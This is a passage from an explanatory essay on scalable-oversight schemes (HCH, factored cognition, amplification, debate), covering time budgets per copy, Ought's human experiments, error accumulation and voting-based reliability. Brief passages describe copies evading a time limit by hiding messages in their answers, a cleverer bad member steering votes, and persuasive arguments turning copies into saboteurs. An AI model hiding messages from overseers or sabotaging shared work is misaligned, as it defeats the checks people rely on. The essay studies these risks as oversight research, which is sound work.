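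This objection is weaker when the tree is only a definition, because nobody has to build it. The assumption about people is a problem in both uses. As another commenter pointed out, multiplying a trillion numbers is in P, but no human can do it, while people easily solve small puzzles of a kind that is hard in general. Complexity classes describe how difficulty grows, but a person's lifespan and attention span are fixed. The same commenter found the debate proof more persuasive than the ones for HCH, because real debaters might well narrow a disagreement step by step, but nobody expects a useful tree to simulate a Turing machine.

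These objections weaken the upper limits in the table less than they weaken the powers. Reaching EXP requires copies who never make mistakes, since a single slip in a chain of a quadrillion steps could ruin the answer. But the argument that a plain-text tree of polynomial depth stays within PSPACE works just as well for copies who make mistakes, because a machine can reproduce the mistakes too.

When choosing a depth, whether a problem can be halved matters more than the difference between PSPACE and EXP. If a problem splits cleanly in two, a few dozen levels already allow more work than anyone could carry out, so the need for computing power is a weak reason to remove the limit. Removing it matters mainly for problems that don't split this way, such as tracing a machine whose memory is too large to fit in a message.

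The time budget matters little in these proofs. Someone has worked out the whole strategy in advance, so a copy needs only enough time to read a message and apply a rule. One commenter imagined engineers who want to calculate the efficiency of a wind turbine but have no good method. The calculation may be well within P, and so need no extra levels in theory, but it may still be impossible to carry out until somebody thinks of a method.

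## What a copy can do in minutes and in hours

A person who has to find a method needs more time than the copies in the complexity proofs, which only have to apply one. *Factored Cognition*, Ought's introduction to its main project, starts from the questions that a person with a computer could answer in 15 minutes. They could look up facts, do calculations and weigh a few considerations. But someone who had never heard of supersymmetry, a proposed symmetry between two kinds of particles, would probably not have time to learn enough to explain what happens when it breaks down.

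Ought then lets the person hand out up to 100 tasks to copies who also have 15 minutes each, but who run so fast that their answers arrive immediately. Together the copies add 25 hours of thinking, which clearly lets the person do more, though hardly 100 times more. A person who consults all 100 copies in 15 minutes has nine seconds to write each question and read the answer, which is enough time to read about 40 words. So a short time budget also limits how many copies are worth consulting.

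### Reading, writing and the time left over

Suppose a copy spends *r* minutes reading its question and writing its answer. If its time budget is *t* minutes, the share left for thinking is (*t* − *r*)/*t*. The table uses *r* = 8.

| Time budget | Useful minutes per copy | Useful share | Copies needed for 600 useful minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 2 | 20% | 300 |
| 15 minutes | 7 | 47% | 86 |
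| 1 hour | 52 | 87% | 12 |
| 8 hours | 472 | 98% | 2 |

The 300 ten-minute copies work for 50 hours in total and the 12 one-hour copies for 12 hours, so going from ten minutes to an hour saves three quarters of the work. Going from an hour to a working day saves very little, because a copy with an hour already spends most of it thinking. Overhead of this size is a good reason to prefer an hour to ten minutes, but no reason to prefer a month to a day.

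The result depends heavily on *r*. A copy who receives "What is 300 * 5019?" reads it in seconds, and ten minutes is plenty. If *r* is 2 minutes, ten-minute copies can spend 80% of their time thinking. Consulting other copies takes more time. If writing a sub-question and reading its reply takes a minute and a half, a 15-minute copy with *r* = 8 can ask four and has one minute left to think about the replies. An hour-long copy with the same *r* could ask ten and still have 37 minutes left.

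This counts only total time, so it treats 300 separate two-minute pieces of thinking as equal to ten continuous hours, though for some problems they are far from equal.

### When a day is not enough

For a hard problem, *r* has to include what a copy must learn before it can start. The commenter cousin_it raised this objection to Christiano's guess that ten levels of one-day copies could get from no calculus to general relativity. cousin_it also asked what a typical day would be like for people at different levels of the tree, and the thread ends without an answer.

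If someone needs 100 hours of study before they can make any progress on a problem, then *t* − *r* is negative for a copy with one day, and a billion such copies make no more progress than one. A copy with a working month of 160 hours would have 60 hours left after studying. On this view, each problem has a minimum time budget per copy, below which adding copies makes no difference.

Christiano's guess can still be right if the copies can also divide the learning. A copy who meets the word "derivative" can ask what it means. Another can ask for the derivative of one particular function, and a third can check the result, so none of them needs to be fluent in calculus. With pointers, the copies could also write a calculus textbook and pass it around, each opening only the page they needed. It's harder to divide the sense of what to try next, which people usually get from working through many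 easier problems themselves. Christiano said that the answer depends on the human at the centre and is hard to know.

In 2018 Ought described much the same case, a problem from halfway through a mathematics textbook, as especially difficult. A reader who has reached that page has solved dozens of simpler problems and picked up concepts and rules of thumb. People who have only 15 minutes each would have to replace all of this with something explicit. Ought wasn't sure how they could do so, but it tentatively suggested translating the relevant parts of the book into detailed statements of meaning, so that someone could later ask whether one proposition implies another.

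This resembles early AI research, which tried with little success to write knowledge down as symbols and rules. Ought hoped to do better because a tree may use exponentially many steps, provided that a trained model eventually replaces the full tree.

Ought listed other problems of this kind. People sometimes give up on a puzzle, go to bed and find the solution in the shower the next day. When they judge whether a politician's statement is true, they gradually adjust an overall impression, often by rules they cannot put into words. Moral concepts may form just as slowly, which could affect whether a tree of copies that each run only briefly can still reflect.

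### Ten minutes many times, or 1,000 days once

In 2019 a participant in an online discussion among alignment researchers asked why anyone would want brief copies. Suppose a trained model can give the answer that an average person would reach after thinking for *t* minutes, the operator can choose any *t*, and the cost of a run is proportional to *t*. Should the operator build a tree of ten-minute answers, or set *t* to 1,000 days and ask once? Would the single long run be any more dangerous than the many short ones?

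A period of 1,000 days contains 1,440,000 minutes. If a ten-minute copy spends 8 minutes on overhead, it has 2 useful minutes, so about 720,000 copies would provide as much useful time. A tree with ten sub-questions per copy passes that number at depth 6, so the number of copies is not the obstacle.

One reply was that the time limit is normally there to make training examples cheaper, not to make the system safer. It only has to be long enough for a person to take in the context and then do some real work. In this view, safety comes from requiring each copy to try to answer the question it was asked and do nothing else. Copies who broke this rule could get around any time limit by hiding messages to one another in their answers, continuing a long train of thought in short pieces.

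If a person who thinks for 1,000 days is solving one small problem after another and keeping notes, a tree of brief copies does roughly the same thing. If long thinking works in some other way, the two could give very different answers.

The participant who asked the question suspected that the length would not matter much to the model. If the model simulated something like a brain, one small step at a time, 1,000 days would just be more steps of the same kind. The person replying doubted this. Large numbers can be multiplied with the same steps as small ones, so learning on small numbers is enough. But someone who has thought about a problem for a year may be in a state of mind that nobody reaches in ten minutes, and a model trained on ten-minute answers has no examples of it.

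The two eventually agreed that they didn't know the shortest time *x* in which everything that can happen in 1,000 days of thinking can also happen. A definition of idealized judgment depends on *x* just as much, even though it needs no training data. If *x* is 15 minutes, a deeper tree can restore whatever brief copies lose, but if *x* is several months, every tree of brief copies will lack some of a person's thinking, however deep it is. *x* presumably also varies by kind of question, as it does between arithmetic and calculus.

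### Stopping the clock for real people

Experiments with people could help estimate *x*, but a real person keeps thinking while waiting for answers. Each of the three workarounds Ought considered has a drawback.

Pausing the timer while a person waits for answers can defeat the purpose of the time limit, because the person can keep thinking. A person with 15 minutes who asks three sub-questions in sequence and waits 15 minutes for each answer has the problem in mind for an hour. Ought wants short sessions partly because everything passed between sessions is then in writing, where others can inspect it. The limit should therefore exclude the 45 minutes of silent thought during the waits.

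The person could instead write a program in advance to combine the replies. This works for adding up three products, but the person never sees the replies and so cannot react to them. The program continues even if the answer to one sub-question is absurd or shows that the next one is pointless.

Ought preferred to hand the work to a new person who continues from notes, but this multiplies the overhead. With three sub-questions, four people each spend 8 minutes reading the workspace and writing for the next person, for a total of 32 minutes instead of 8. Ought suggested that one might as well drop the single 15-minute session and give each worker 15 minutes to make just one change.

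Follow-up questions, which strong trees allow, raise the same problem. Nobody can return a person to the state they were in an hour ago, let alone repeatedly, to ask different follow-ups. Ought would again use new people and rely on the notes to put them in roughly the same frame of mind. All this makes the job harder for real workers than for the copies in the definition, who remember everything they were thinking when they stopped to wait.

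### Small tasks for one person

The simplest experiment splits a task without handing any of it to someone else. Cheng, Teevan and colleagues (2015), in *Break It Down*, gave 110 people one of three jobs, each in a whole version and a split version:

- Adding up ten prices on a receipt. In the split version, participants saw one price at a time and added it to a running total.
- Sorting seven lines of numbers by how many odd numbers each contained. In the split version, they compared two lines at a time.
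- Typing out about 30 seconds of an audiobook. In the split version, they heard it in five parts.

Each participant did both versions of one job, with and without interruptions, in random order. Splitting the work made it slower overall but more accurate in all three jobs. In Cheng and colleagues' statistical model, the error rate for uninterrupted receipts fell from about 10% to about 5%. On average, 77% of participants said the split version was easier. There was also weak evidence that interruptions delayed people less when the pieces were small.

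Cheng and colleagues suggest that the extra steps helped by making people write down what they would otherwise have had to remember. Unlike the other tasks, transcription took no longer when split into pieces, probably because people were already pausing the recording and working through it in parts. For a task like that, *x* is a few seconds.

The result is encouraging for small pieces, but the researchers removed most of the difficulties of a consultation tree. They chose tasks that split cleanly and worked out the split themselves, and the same person did every piece, so nobody had to take over someone else's unfinished work. Even undivided, no task took longer than a few minutes. Cheng and colleagues note that many complex tasks have no obvious structure of this kind, and that splitting may not help people sort only three lines, because they can hold those in memory.

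### Programming in ten-minute turns

From September to November 2018, Ought tested the handover in a game called Relay. A player had ten minutes to work on a programming problem, with a shared document for notes and a shared editor for code. A new player who had not seen any of the work then took over the notes and code. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that checks answers automatically. A simple one is to count the ways of writing 100 as a sum of two or more positive whole numbers. Ought estimated that a player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

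The 103 volunteers started 40 problems, worked for 48 hours in total and solved four. The method may be better than this result suggests. Forty-eight hours is 288 ten-minute turns, or about seven turns (72 minutes) per problem, so many problems got no more time than a single player might have needed. Only 25 had chains of more than five people. Most players had little practice, and nobody ran a proper comparison with people working alone. Ought concluded only that inexperienced relay teams are probably less efficient at such problems.

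The individual chains are more informative than the totals. On the problem "Prize Strings", players quickly built on others' work and reached the right answer. On "A Scoop of Blancmange", thirteen attempts produced a number wrong by one part in a hundred million, which the website does not accept.

The longest chain, on a problem about numbers whose neighbouring digits differ by one, had 41 players and lasted nearly seven hours. A mistake in one line of code stayed in the program until the end. A player had to understand both the problem and a fairly large program to find it, and ten minutes was not enough for both.

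One player later described opening a ten-page document that listed everything others had tried but gave no clear next step. In a few cases, reading the problem and the notes took the whole ten minutes, so *r* was equal to *t*. The player made the most progress when someone earlier had left a small job that needed no wider understanding, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime, which took one turn.

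So workers can change *r*. Some Relay players began crossing out or labeling old notes so that others would know what to skip, and on one problem several spent their turns tidying the document and writing out next steps. Those turns didn't directly advance the solution, but they gave later players more time to think. This work would help much less if every player had an hour.

Relay is a chain, so the document grows with every turn. A tree might have less trouble with long notes, because a copy many levels down may receive just one sentence. But the bug in the 41-person chain would be hard to find in a tree too. A copy who wrote the faulty line from a short instruction would have no reason to doubt it, and a copy who saw only the final result would not know where to look.

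The game's inventor expected its difficulty to depend strongly on turn length. Ten seconds per player seemed impossible and two weeks fairly easy. Some kinds of programming, such as building the visible part of a website, might take less than twice as long in ten-minute turns. Translating a complicated English sentence into idiomatic French without translation software might be impossible at that length, however many copies took part. Ought used only ten-minute turns, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly the difficulty falls as *t* rises.

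### Letting the workers split the task

Ought (2018) reported that its early work with people took about 100 hours of participants' time, divided evenly between Relay and Mosaic, an app for trees of questions. In Mosaic, participants could send sub-questions to one another, and each saw only the question in front of them. Ought held seven one-hour sessions over two months, each with seven to ten people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. It called the sessions exploratory and did not treat them as substantial evidence for or against the idea. They served mainly to improve the software and the choice of questions.

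An earlier system, Turkomatic, tried recursive splitting with ordinary paid workers. Anand Kulkarni, Matthew Can and Björn Hartmann presented it in 2012. It asked online workers to solve a task or divide it into smaller ones, which went to other workers who could divide them again. When the workers did all the planning, the results were only partly successful. Quality improved substantially when the person who ordered the work could watch the plan develop and correct it.

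A consultation tree has nobody in that position. Only the copy who made a bad division could correct it, and that copy may have spent most of its time making it. But copies of the person who asked the question have more reason to care about the result than strangers doing piecework, and they share that person's vocabulary and habits. Copies would probably divide tasks better than Turkomatic's workers did, but nobody knows by how much.

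Even a good plan can get in the way once work has started. Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein (2018), in *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough*, argue that crowdsourcing workflows, the plans that divide a job among online workers, constrain complex work. A tree is more flexible than a fixed workflow, because a copy can read one answer before choosing the next question. But a copy lower down that realises it was asked the wrong question can only say so in its reply, and the copy above then needs enough time left to understand the objection and start again. A copy with an hour probably has that time, but one with ten minutes, 8 of which went on reading and writing, does not.

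### Judging an argument a few sentences at a time

Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) reports that the organisation had moved from breaking down tasks to breaking down evaluation. In the new experiments, experts did the work, and participants who each saw only a small part of it had to judge whether it was right. *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) describes the most detailed of these experiments.

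An expert read one of Roger Ebert's film reviews and made a claim about it, for example that the film takes a progressive view of gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90% sure whether the claim was true or false. Either way, the expert built the best case for it out of sub-claims and short quotations. A second expert chose quotations that undermined the case. The judges, who never saw the review, estimated how likely each step was to be valid.

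Ought measures depth by levels of argument, not levels of people. At depth 0, judges see only the claim. At depth 1, they also see quotations for and against it. At depth 2, some judges see the claim with its sub-claims, while others each see one sub-claim with its quotations. The system accepts the claim only if every step passes. At least four people judged each step. Ought collected 2,722 judgments on 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones.

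| Depth of argument | Claims classified correctly | True claims accepted | Accepted claims that were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 8% | 100% |
| 1 | 65% | 36% | 82% |
| 2 | 69% | 42% | 91% |

Someone who rejected every claim would be right about half the time, so the quotations helped. The second level of argument may not have helped, because Ought could not tell whether depths 1 and 2 really differed, and some judges at depth 2 had the advantage of seeing more text.

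The percentages are also too favorable. Judges disagreed widely, so Ought had to choose how to combine their estimates and how high a combined estimate had to be for a step to pass. It made these choices after seeing the data, separately for each depth. Three other choices at depth 2 gave accuracies of 67%, 59% and 55%. The experts who wrote the claims worked for Ought, knew the purpose of the experiment, and had instructions to choose claims that suited arguments of depth 2.

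The judges made these mistakes because they lacked context from the rest of the review. One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called them "rich kids" and "brats", by which the reviewer meant immature adults. Clues to this, such as a mention that one of them had finished college, were spread through the review, and the second expert could not fit them into a 200-character quotation. Some true claims failed for a similar reason, since a paragraph can make a reviewer's admiration for a film clear even though no sentence in it is a compliment.

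Other mistakes came from steps that were still too complicated. One claim was that a reviewer was glad to see a film's political statement reach the world despite a ban in China. The sub-claims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was glad about its spread. The judges overlooked that nothing linked the reviewer's gladness to the film's politics; the reviewer was in fact pleased about its artistic treatment of history. The second expert could not point out the missing link because the rules allowed only quotations from the review, and quoting a passage cannot show that something is absent.

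These results often concern message size, though they may seem to be about time. A review has up to about 5,000 characters, fewer than a thousand words, which anyone could read in four minutes. The judges struggled with the activists because, as low-bandwidth copies, the judges saw only a few hundred characters, and spending an hour on them would not have helped. Longer thinking might have helped with the Chinese film, where everything needed to spot the gap was on the screen.

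The distinction matters when choosing a time budget. Giving copies more time is useful only if they receive enough material to use it on.

### What a failed trial can show

None of these experiments came near the goal of getting people with a few minutes each to solve a hard textbook exercise without having read the book. A participant in another online discussion pointed out that iterated amplification might work even if no human experiment ever achieved this. An alignment researcher agreed, and did not expect a small number of people to manage it without additional tricks. The researcher thought Ought had never expected it either. Ought had talked from early on about much larger trees, in which software would reuse earlier answers and do some of the splitting. The researcher believed Ought picked tasks where success would help make a case for safety but failure would not refute factored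 cognition.

This reply is fair, because the trees in the experiments were tiny. By late 2019 Ought had more than 60 participants, who together worked over 150 hours a week. At 15 minutes per copy, a full tree of depth 3 with ten sub-questions each has 1,111 copies and takes about 278 hours, or almost two weeks at that rate. Depth 4 would take four or five months. Depth 6, which has about as many copies as the 1,000-day comparison requires, would take more than 35 years. Real workers also lose their train of thought at each handover, so a true tree of copies should do better than a team of the same size.

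If the reply is right that no failure at a feasible size counts against large trees, then the experiments cannot support much pessimism, but confidence in large trees has to come from something other than these experiments. A more useful test would measure whether results improve with each added level while the time per person stays the same. Ought hoped to show this and expected arguments of depth 5 to settle many more claims than arguments of depth 2, but its data were too noisy to distinguish depth 2 from depth 1. None of these experiments varied the time per person while holding the task fixed, which would be necessary to estimate *x*.

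Partial automation doesn't let such tests go much deeper, apart from what reusing stored answers would save. If software did nine tenths of the copies' work, the same number of people could staff a tree ten times as large, which is one more level if each copy asks ten sub-questions.

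## How mistakes accumulate as the tree grows

Each new level adds copies to do the work, and any of them may get something wrong. Suppose that a copy returns a bad answer with probability *ε*, its error rate, that the copies' mistakes are independent, and that one mistake anywhere spoils the final answer. A copy then does its part correctly with probability 1 − *ε*, and all *N* copies do so with probability (1 − *ε*)^*N*. The tree fails with probability

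1 − (1 − *ε*)^*N*,

which is close to *Nε* as long as *Nε* is small. The table assumes an error rate of one in a thousand and three sub-questions per copy.

| Depth | Copies | Chance that the answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 13 | 1.3% |
| 5 | 364 | about 30% |
| 7 | 3,280 | 96% |
| 10 | 88,573 | almost 100% |

A more careful person only delays the problem, because each level roughly triples the number of copies. Cutting the error rate to one in ten thousand lets the tree grow about two levels deeper before it fails as often. With that error rate, a tree of depth 7 fails 28% of the time.

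An error rate of one in a thousand is optimistic, because people typically write only 95% to 98% of sentences, lines of code or spreadsheet formulas correctly. With *ε* = 2%, even the 13-copy tree fails 23% of the time.

A tree of copies resembles a spreadsheet, in which each formula uses the results of others and a few cells at the end hold the answer. Panko (2016) reviewed the research on spreadsheet errors and concluded that any one cell is unlikely to contain an error, but a large spreadsheet very probably has at least one wrong bottom-line value. Developers are still highly confident in their spreadsheets, apparently because people notice very few of the errors they make. A copy's stated confidence in an answer therefore gives the copy above only weak evidence that the answer is correct.

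The time budget affects both *N* and *ε*. In the earlier example, 600 useful minutes took 300 ten-minute copies or 12 one-hour copies. If every copy had an error rate of 0.001, the ten-minute copies would fail as a group 26% of the time and the one-hour copies 1.2%. But someone who works for 52 useful minutes has more chances to slip than someone who works for two. If people make mistakes at a steady rate per useful minute, the two groups fail equally often. Longer budgets help if the mistakes come from handing work over, or if copies use the extra time to check. Cheng and colleagues' results with receipts are a small piece of evidence for shorter budgets, since people made about half as many errors when they added one price at a time.

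### When a copy catches the mistake

The formula overestimates how often trees fail when their copies read replies critically. Ought points out that a mistake by the top copy always spoils the answer, while a mistake lower down does so only if the copies who use the mistaken reply are not careful enough.

Suppose each copy misses a share *s* of the wrong replies it receives and corrects the rest. A mistake *k* levels down reaches the final answer only if *k* copies in a row miss it, which has probability *s*^*k*. There are 3^*k* copies at that level, so it contributes an average of *ε*(3*s*)^*k* uncaught mistakes. If 3*s* is less than 1, each level contributes less than the one above it, and the total stays bounded however deep the tree becomes.

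| Wrong replies that each copy catches | Depth 2 | Depth 5 | Depth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% | 30% | almost 100% |
| Half | 0.5% | 2% | 15% |
| Three quarters | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.4% |

With three sub-questions per copy, each copy has to catch more than two thirds of the mistakes to keep them from accumulating as the tree grows. With ten, it has to catch more than 90%, so wide trees are harder to keep reliable than narrow ones of the same depth.

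In eight laboratory experiments, a total of 982 participants found 63% of the errors that researchers had planted in spreadsheets. Those participants were looking for errors and could see the formulas, whereas a copy usually sees only the reply. The top copy in Ought's multiplication would probably notice if 300 × 5019 came back as 150,570, because a rough estimate gives 1.5 million. If it came back as 1,505,900, the copy would have to redo the multiplication to find the error.

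Even a thorough search may not find the mistake. This is the case in the obfuscated arguments problem, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate with a test of whether a number is prime.

The formula also implies, oddly, that checking always makes the tree less reliable, because a copy whose only job is to check another's answer adds one to *N*. Roush (2013), in *Justification and the Growth of Error*, discusses this paradox for reasoning in general. If a conclusion needs two claims to be true, their probabilities multiply, and each added claim lowers the product. But consulting an expert or checking a proof is a step about the reliability of another step, and Roush argues that error grows differently there and can even shrink.

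Suppose a copy is right 90% of the time, and a checker judges answers correctly 95% of the time. If the checker rejects an answer, a fresh copy tries again and nobody checks the second attempt. The checker accepts a bad answer in 0.5% of all cases. It rejects 14% of answers, rightly or wrongly, and a tenth of the replacements are bad, which adds 1.4%. Checking therefore lowers the final error rate from 10% to 1.9%. Multiplying 90% by 95% would give an error rate of 14.5%, but that assumes the copy and the checker must both be right.

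Ought's scheme of revisable replies lets later workers correct a mistake that nobody caught in time. A tree can also go wrong when every copy acts sensibly, because nobody can see all of it. For such cases, Ought suggested giving copies a command that turns the tree of questions and answers into data, which other copies can inspect in pieces. A copy might ask, for example, whether any part of the tree had searched through more than a million options. Ought suspected that this inspection would be hard for the same reasons that solving the original problem in pieces is hard, so a tree might already need to be good at solving problems in pieces before it could benefit.

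### Three copies and a vote

Engineers make computers reliable by running a calculation three times and taking the majority result. In October 2016 Christiano proposed something similar for copies of a person, under the name reliability amplification. He was mainly concerned with copies who by chance stop trying to help, but the arithmetic is the same for honest mistakes. In *Universality and security amplification*, he imagines having an urge to watch the world burn one day in a million, and hopes that a group of copies could reduce this to one day in a billion.

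In his scheme, three copies discuss a question and each proposes an answer. Each copy then votes for all the proposals it approves of, and the group picks the one with the most votes, breaking ties at random. If each copy has a small chance *ε* of being bad, the chance that exactly one is bad is about 3*ε*, and the chance that two or more are bad is only about 3*ε*². If a single bad copy's proposal wins a third of the time, as it would in a random draw, the group fails with probability of about *ε*, which is no better than one copy alone. If it wins a quarter of the time, the error rate falls by only a quarter, and cutting it tenfold would take eight rounds of voting, with groups made of groups, and 6,561 copies for one question. If the two good copies always recognise each other's answers, the error rate falls to about 3*ε*².

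Suppose such an ideal group of three handles each question in the earlier tree, agreeing on the sub-questions and sending up one reply. With *ε* = 0.001, a group fails about three times in a million, so the tree fails about 0.1% of the time at depth 5, down from 30%. At depth 10 it still fails 23% of the time, because it has 88,573 groups and a bad reply from any one of them spoils the answer.

The error rate stops growing with depth if each of the three copies asks its own sub-questions and gets its own replies. A mistake far down then affects only one of the three votes above it, and every level of voting can correct the mistakes below. The top group fails about three times in a million at any depth. However, each group now depends on nine groups on the next level instead of three, so a tree of depth 10 needs about 12 billion copies instead of 266,000. This arrangement also works only if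 the error rate of a single copy is below about 3%. Above that, mistakes accumulate faster than voting can correct them.

Christiano saw several ways in which copies differ from computers. One is that two sensible people may give different good answers to the same question, while two correct computers give the same result. In his example, a question has 99 good answers and one bad one, and each copy picks at random. If the copies with good answers cannot tell that the others' answers are good too, the error rate will never fall below 1%.

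Plans that take several steps make agreement harder. A copy who asks a sub-question usually has some idea of how to use the reply. If three copies have three different ideas and the group picks one, the other two copies cannot continue it, so the group depends on one copy from then on. Christiano proposes that the copies work out a joint plan that any of them could continue. Ought's relay programmers tried something similar with their notes, with mixed success.

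The scheme also needs the members to be about equally able. If the bad member is much cleverer than the two good ones, it can steer the vote towards whichever of their proposals contains a flaw they have missed. This is a minor worry for copies of one person with equal help from the copies below them, but it matters more if a trained AI system replaces the copies.

Discussion also takes time. If it takes 5 minutes to read two other proposals, criticise them and vote, a 15-minute copy with 7 useful minutes has only 2 left for the question itself, while an hour-long copy still has 47. Among very brief copies, voting could therefore cause more errors than it removes, and Christiano was not sure that the lost time could be made up.

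### Gaining ability without losing reliability

Christiano's plan was to alternate between the two steps. Let a capability step, such as allowing a copy to consult others, raise the system's ability by Δ′ and multiply its error rate by *R*′. Let a reliability step, such as a vote, divide the error rate by *R* and lower ability by Δ. Undoing the errors from one capability step takes log *R*′/log *R* reliability steps, which together cost Δ × log *R*′/log *R* in ability. The system comes out ahead if Δ′ is larger than this cost, or in other words if

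Δ′/log *R*′ > Δ/log *R*.

Suppose a capability step replaces one copy with a 13-copy tree, so *R*′ is about 13, and adds 10 points of ability on some scale. Suppose also that each vote lowers ability by 2 points. If a vote divides the error rate by 10, the system needs about 1.1 votes per capability step, which subtract about 2 points and leave a gain of about 8. If a vote removes only a quarter of the errors, the system needs almost nine votes per step, which subtract about 18 points and leave it less able than when it started.

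In the best case, a vote roughly squares the error rate, so it helps more when mistakes are already rare. Repeated rounds of building trees and voting can therefore reduce a careful person's errors but increase those of someone slightly less careful. If copies start with an error rate of 0.1%, one round of building three 13-copy trees and voting among them lowers it to about 0.05%. If the improved group then takes every place in the next trees, another round lowers it to 0.01%. If copies start at 1%, the rate rises to 4% and then to 38%.

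Christiano thought his condition was quite plausible but far from certain, and that cascading failures might be fatal to the whole approach if voting does not work well. He considered voting or a similar repair necessary whenever an AI system learns by imitating the assisted person, because each round of training would otherwise add mistakes. A system that learns from the person's ratings already has some protection. If the person rates badly 1% of the time, the average rating of any action shifts by at most about 1%, which should rarely make a terrible action look best.

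### Mistakes that every copy makes

All this assumes that the copies make mistakes independently. But they are the same person, with the same gaps in knowledge and the same bad habits, so they will all get some of the same questions wrong. Suppose that one mistake in ten is shared. With *ε* = 0.001, all three copies are then wrong on one question in 10,000, and the ideal vote corrects nearly all the other mistakes. The tree of depth 5 fails about 3.7% of the time instead of 0.1%, and the tree of depth 10 almost always fails. Using three million voters instead of three would only lower the depth-5 tree's failure rate to 3.6%. If half of all mistakes are shared, that rate is about 17%.

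Voting increases the error rate on any question that a copy usually gets wrong, as a commenter on Christiano's proposal noticed. If copies are independently wrong 60% of the time, a majority of three is wrong 65% of the time, and if they are wrong 90% of the time, the majority is wrong 97% of the time.

If the definition of the tree is taken literally, voting may not correct any mistakes. If the person is fully predictable, all the copies make the same mistakes. Voting helps only to the extent that copies vary, either by chance or because somebody gives them different wording or a different starting point.

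Experiments that ask one person the same question twice give some idea of how much a person's answers vary. *Measuring the crowd within again* describes the best-known one, in which the psychologists Vul and Pashler asked people eight general-knowledge questions and then, unexpectedly, asked for a second guess at each. The average of the two guesses was more accurate than a single guess, and the gain was larger when the guesses were three weeks apart. *Two Out of Three Ain’t Bad* reports a benefit from combining several decisions by one observer about whether unfamiliar faces match. This is closer to a vote, because the observer is not estimating a number.

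The gain from averaging one person's estimates seems to disappear as people get better at a task. Fiechter and Kornell (2021), in *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected by expertise*, showed people between 50 and 100 asterisks and asked how many there were. Averaging one person's estimates improved accuracy, and averaging different people's estimates improved it more. In a second experiment, people first had 12 practice trials with feedback. They became much more accurate, but each person's estimates varied so little that averaging them no longer helped, while averaging across people still did.

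This is a problem for the tree, because anyone choosing the person to copy would want someone careful and well trained, whose copies may all give nearly the same answer. Copies have one advantage over a person who guesses twice, because they cannot remember each other's answers. Researchers think the three-week delay helped because people forgot their first guess. Estimating asterisks is very different from judging an argument, so it is hard to guess from these results what share of a person's mistakes all the copies would make.

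Christiano treats chance failures and consistent ones as separate problems. He expects a large group of copies to deal with chance failures, but if a clever argument persuades one copy to sabotage the work, showing it to ten copies produces ten saboteurs. Someone may design such an argument on purpose, but an honest question can also mislead every copy.

Since asking the same question again does not help, the copies have to ask a different one. The top copy can check 351 × 5019 by having another copy add 351 × 5000 and 351 × 19, which again gives 1,755,000 + 6,669 = 1,761,669. A copy who always slips when multiplying by 50 would not slip here. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute, makes the general point that in trees with human answers at the bottom, sampling more answers to a question can remove noise, but if people are consistently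 wrong about it, the tree has to reach its conclusion through other questions.

The post assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction *ε* of questions and that nobody knows which. It therefore changes the rules of debate so that Bob, who attacks the answer, may overwrite what the human says on any set of questions up to that fraction. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice wins only when she has an argument that still holds whichever set Bob overwrites.

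It is hard to choose the questions over which to measure the fraction. People might be wrong about only one everyday question in 10,000, but the questions asked in a tree are not everyday ones, and people might be wrong about most of them. In one commenter's example, Alice and Bob dispute whether a particular computer program ever halts. Bob can overwrite every answer that bears on that program, because those are a tiny share of the answers to all questions about programs. Alice then has nothing left to argue with unless she can prove the answer herself. So the rule protects conclusions with many separate lines of support, but it may rule out true ones that depend on a single narrow topic.

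*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that copies of an AI model have the same weakness because they share weights and training data, and that existing oversight methods have no good way to combine evidence with correlated errors.

### A question misunderstood at the top

Votes and checks also can't ensure that the tree is answering the right question. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who expects HCH to fail for much the same reasons as real bureaucracies, argued that no part of the tree can correct a misunderstanding at the top. If the first copy's sub-questions fail to convey what it wants, the copies below may answer each one perfectly and still not give it what it wants. Only the first copy knows what the question was for, so the others can't check whether their answers serve that purpose.

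He made a similar point about judging answers. If someone knows too little about a field to tell a real expert from a respected fraud, adding levels does not supply the missing knowledge, because they also know too little to choose an adviser who can tell the difference, or to choose someone else to pick that adviser.

Joe Collman, who defended HCH in the same discussion, replied that the top copy does not have to divide a difficult question. It could pass the question unchanged to something like a scientific community, in which some teams try different approaches while others criticise and summarise their work. Each copy could receive a pointer to the question above its own, to see what the answer was for, and could ask at every step whether anything was ambiguous. Since a tree that is only defined uses no resources, it could devote more than 99% of its effort to such precautions. Collman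 thought Wentworth had mostly shown that HCH would be inefficient.

Wentworth answered that passing the question on unaltered is not enough, because its wording only approximates what the person wants to know. In software companies, he said, a manager can explain a whole problem in reasonable detail and the programmers still build the wrong thing. He also objected to relying on the people at the centre to think of the right precautions as they go. If they have overlooked an important question, watching the tree at work will not reveal it, because they would have to know the question already to notice that nobody had asked it.

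Copies have one advantage over programmers. A copy uses words just as the person at the top does and remembers everything the person knew when it was copied, so it should misread the person less often than an employee would. It lacks whatever the top copy has worked out since then, but that is not much with a time budget of 15 minutes. However, if the person has put the question badly without realising it, the copies are likely to find the wording as natural as the person did, and every team in Collman's community will start from the same error.

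The evidence from companies is also open to dispute. In another discussion, the researcher Wei Dai pointed out that economists explain most failures of organisations by conflicts of interest among their members, and copies with the same values have no such conflicts. Wentworth replied that he had worked at start-ups of about 20 people who all wanted the company to succeed but still had plenty of coordination problems. He thinks this is because people are bad at finding clean ways to divide a new problem. If so, copies would have the same difficulty, but a few start-ups are weak evidence for how a very large tree would behave.

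Wentworth made an exception for a faithful simulation of a person thinking about a problem for a long time. The simulated person can also misunderstand their own question, but no more badly than they would have in life, and they have time to notice. Collman was less confident about trees that people have to approximate through training, because these could not include such elaborate precautions. A shallow tree, such as one with 13 copies, offers few opportunities for chance mistakes, but it also has no room for rival teams and critics who might discover that the top copy asked the wrong question.

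## Tests on trees of language-model calls

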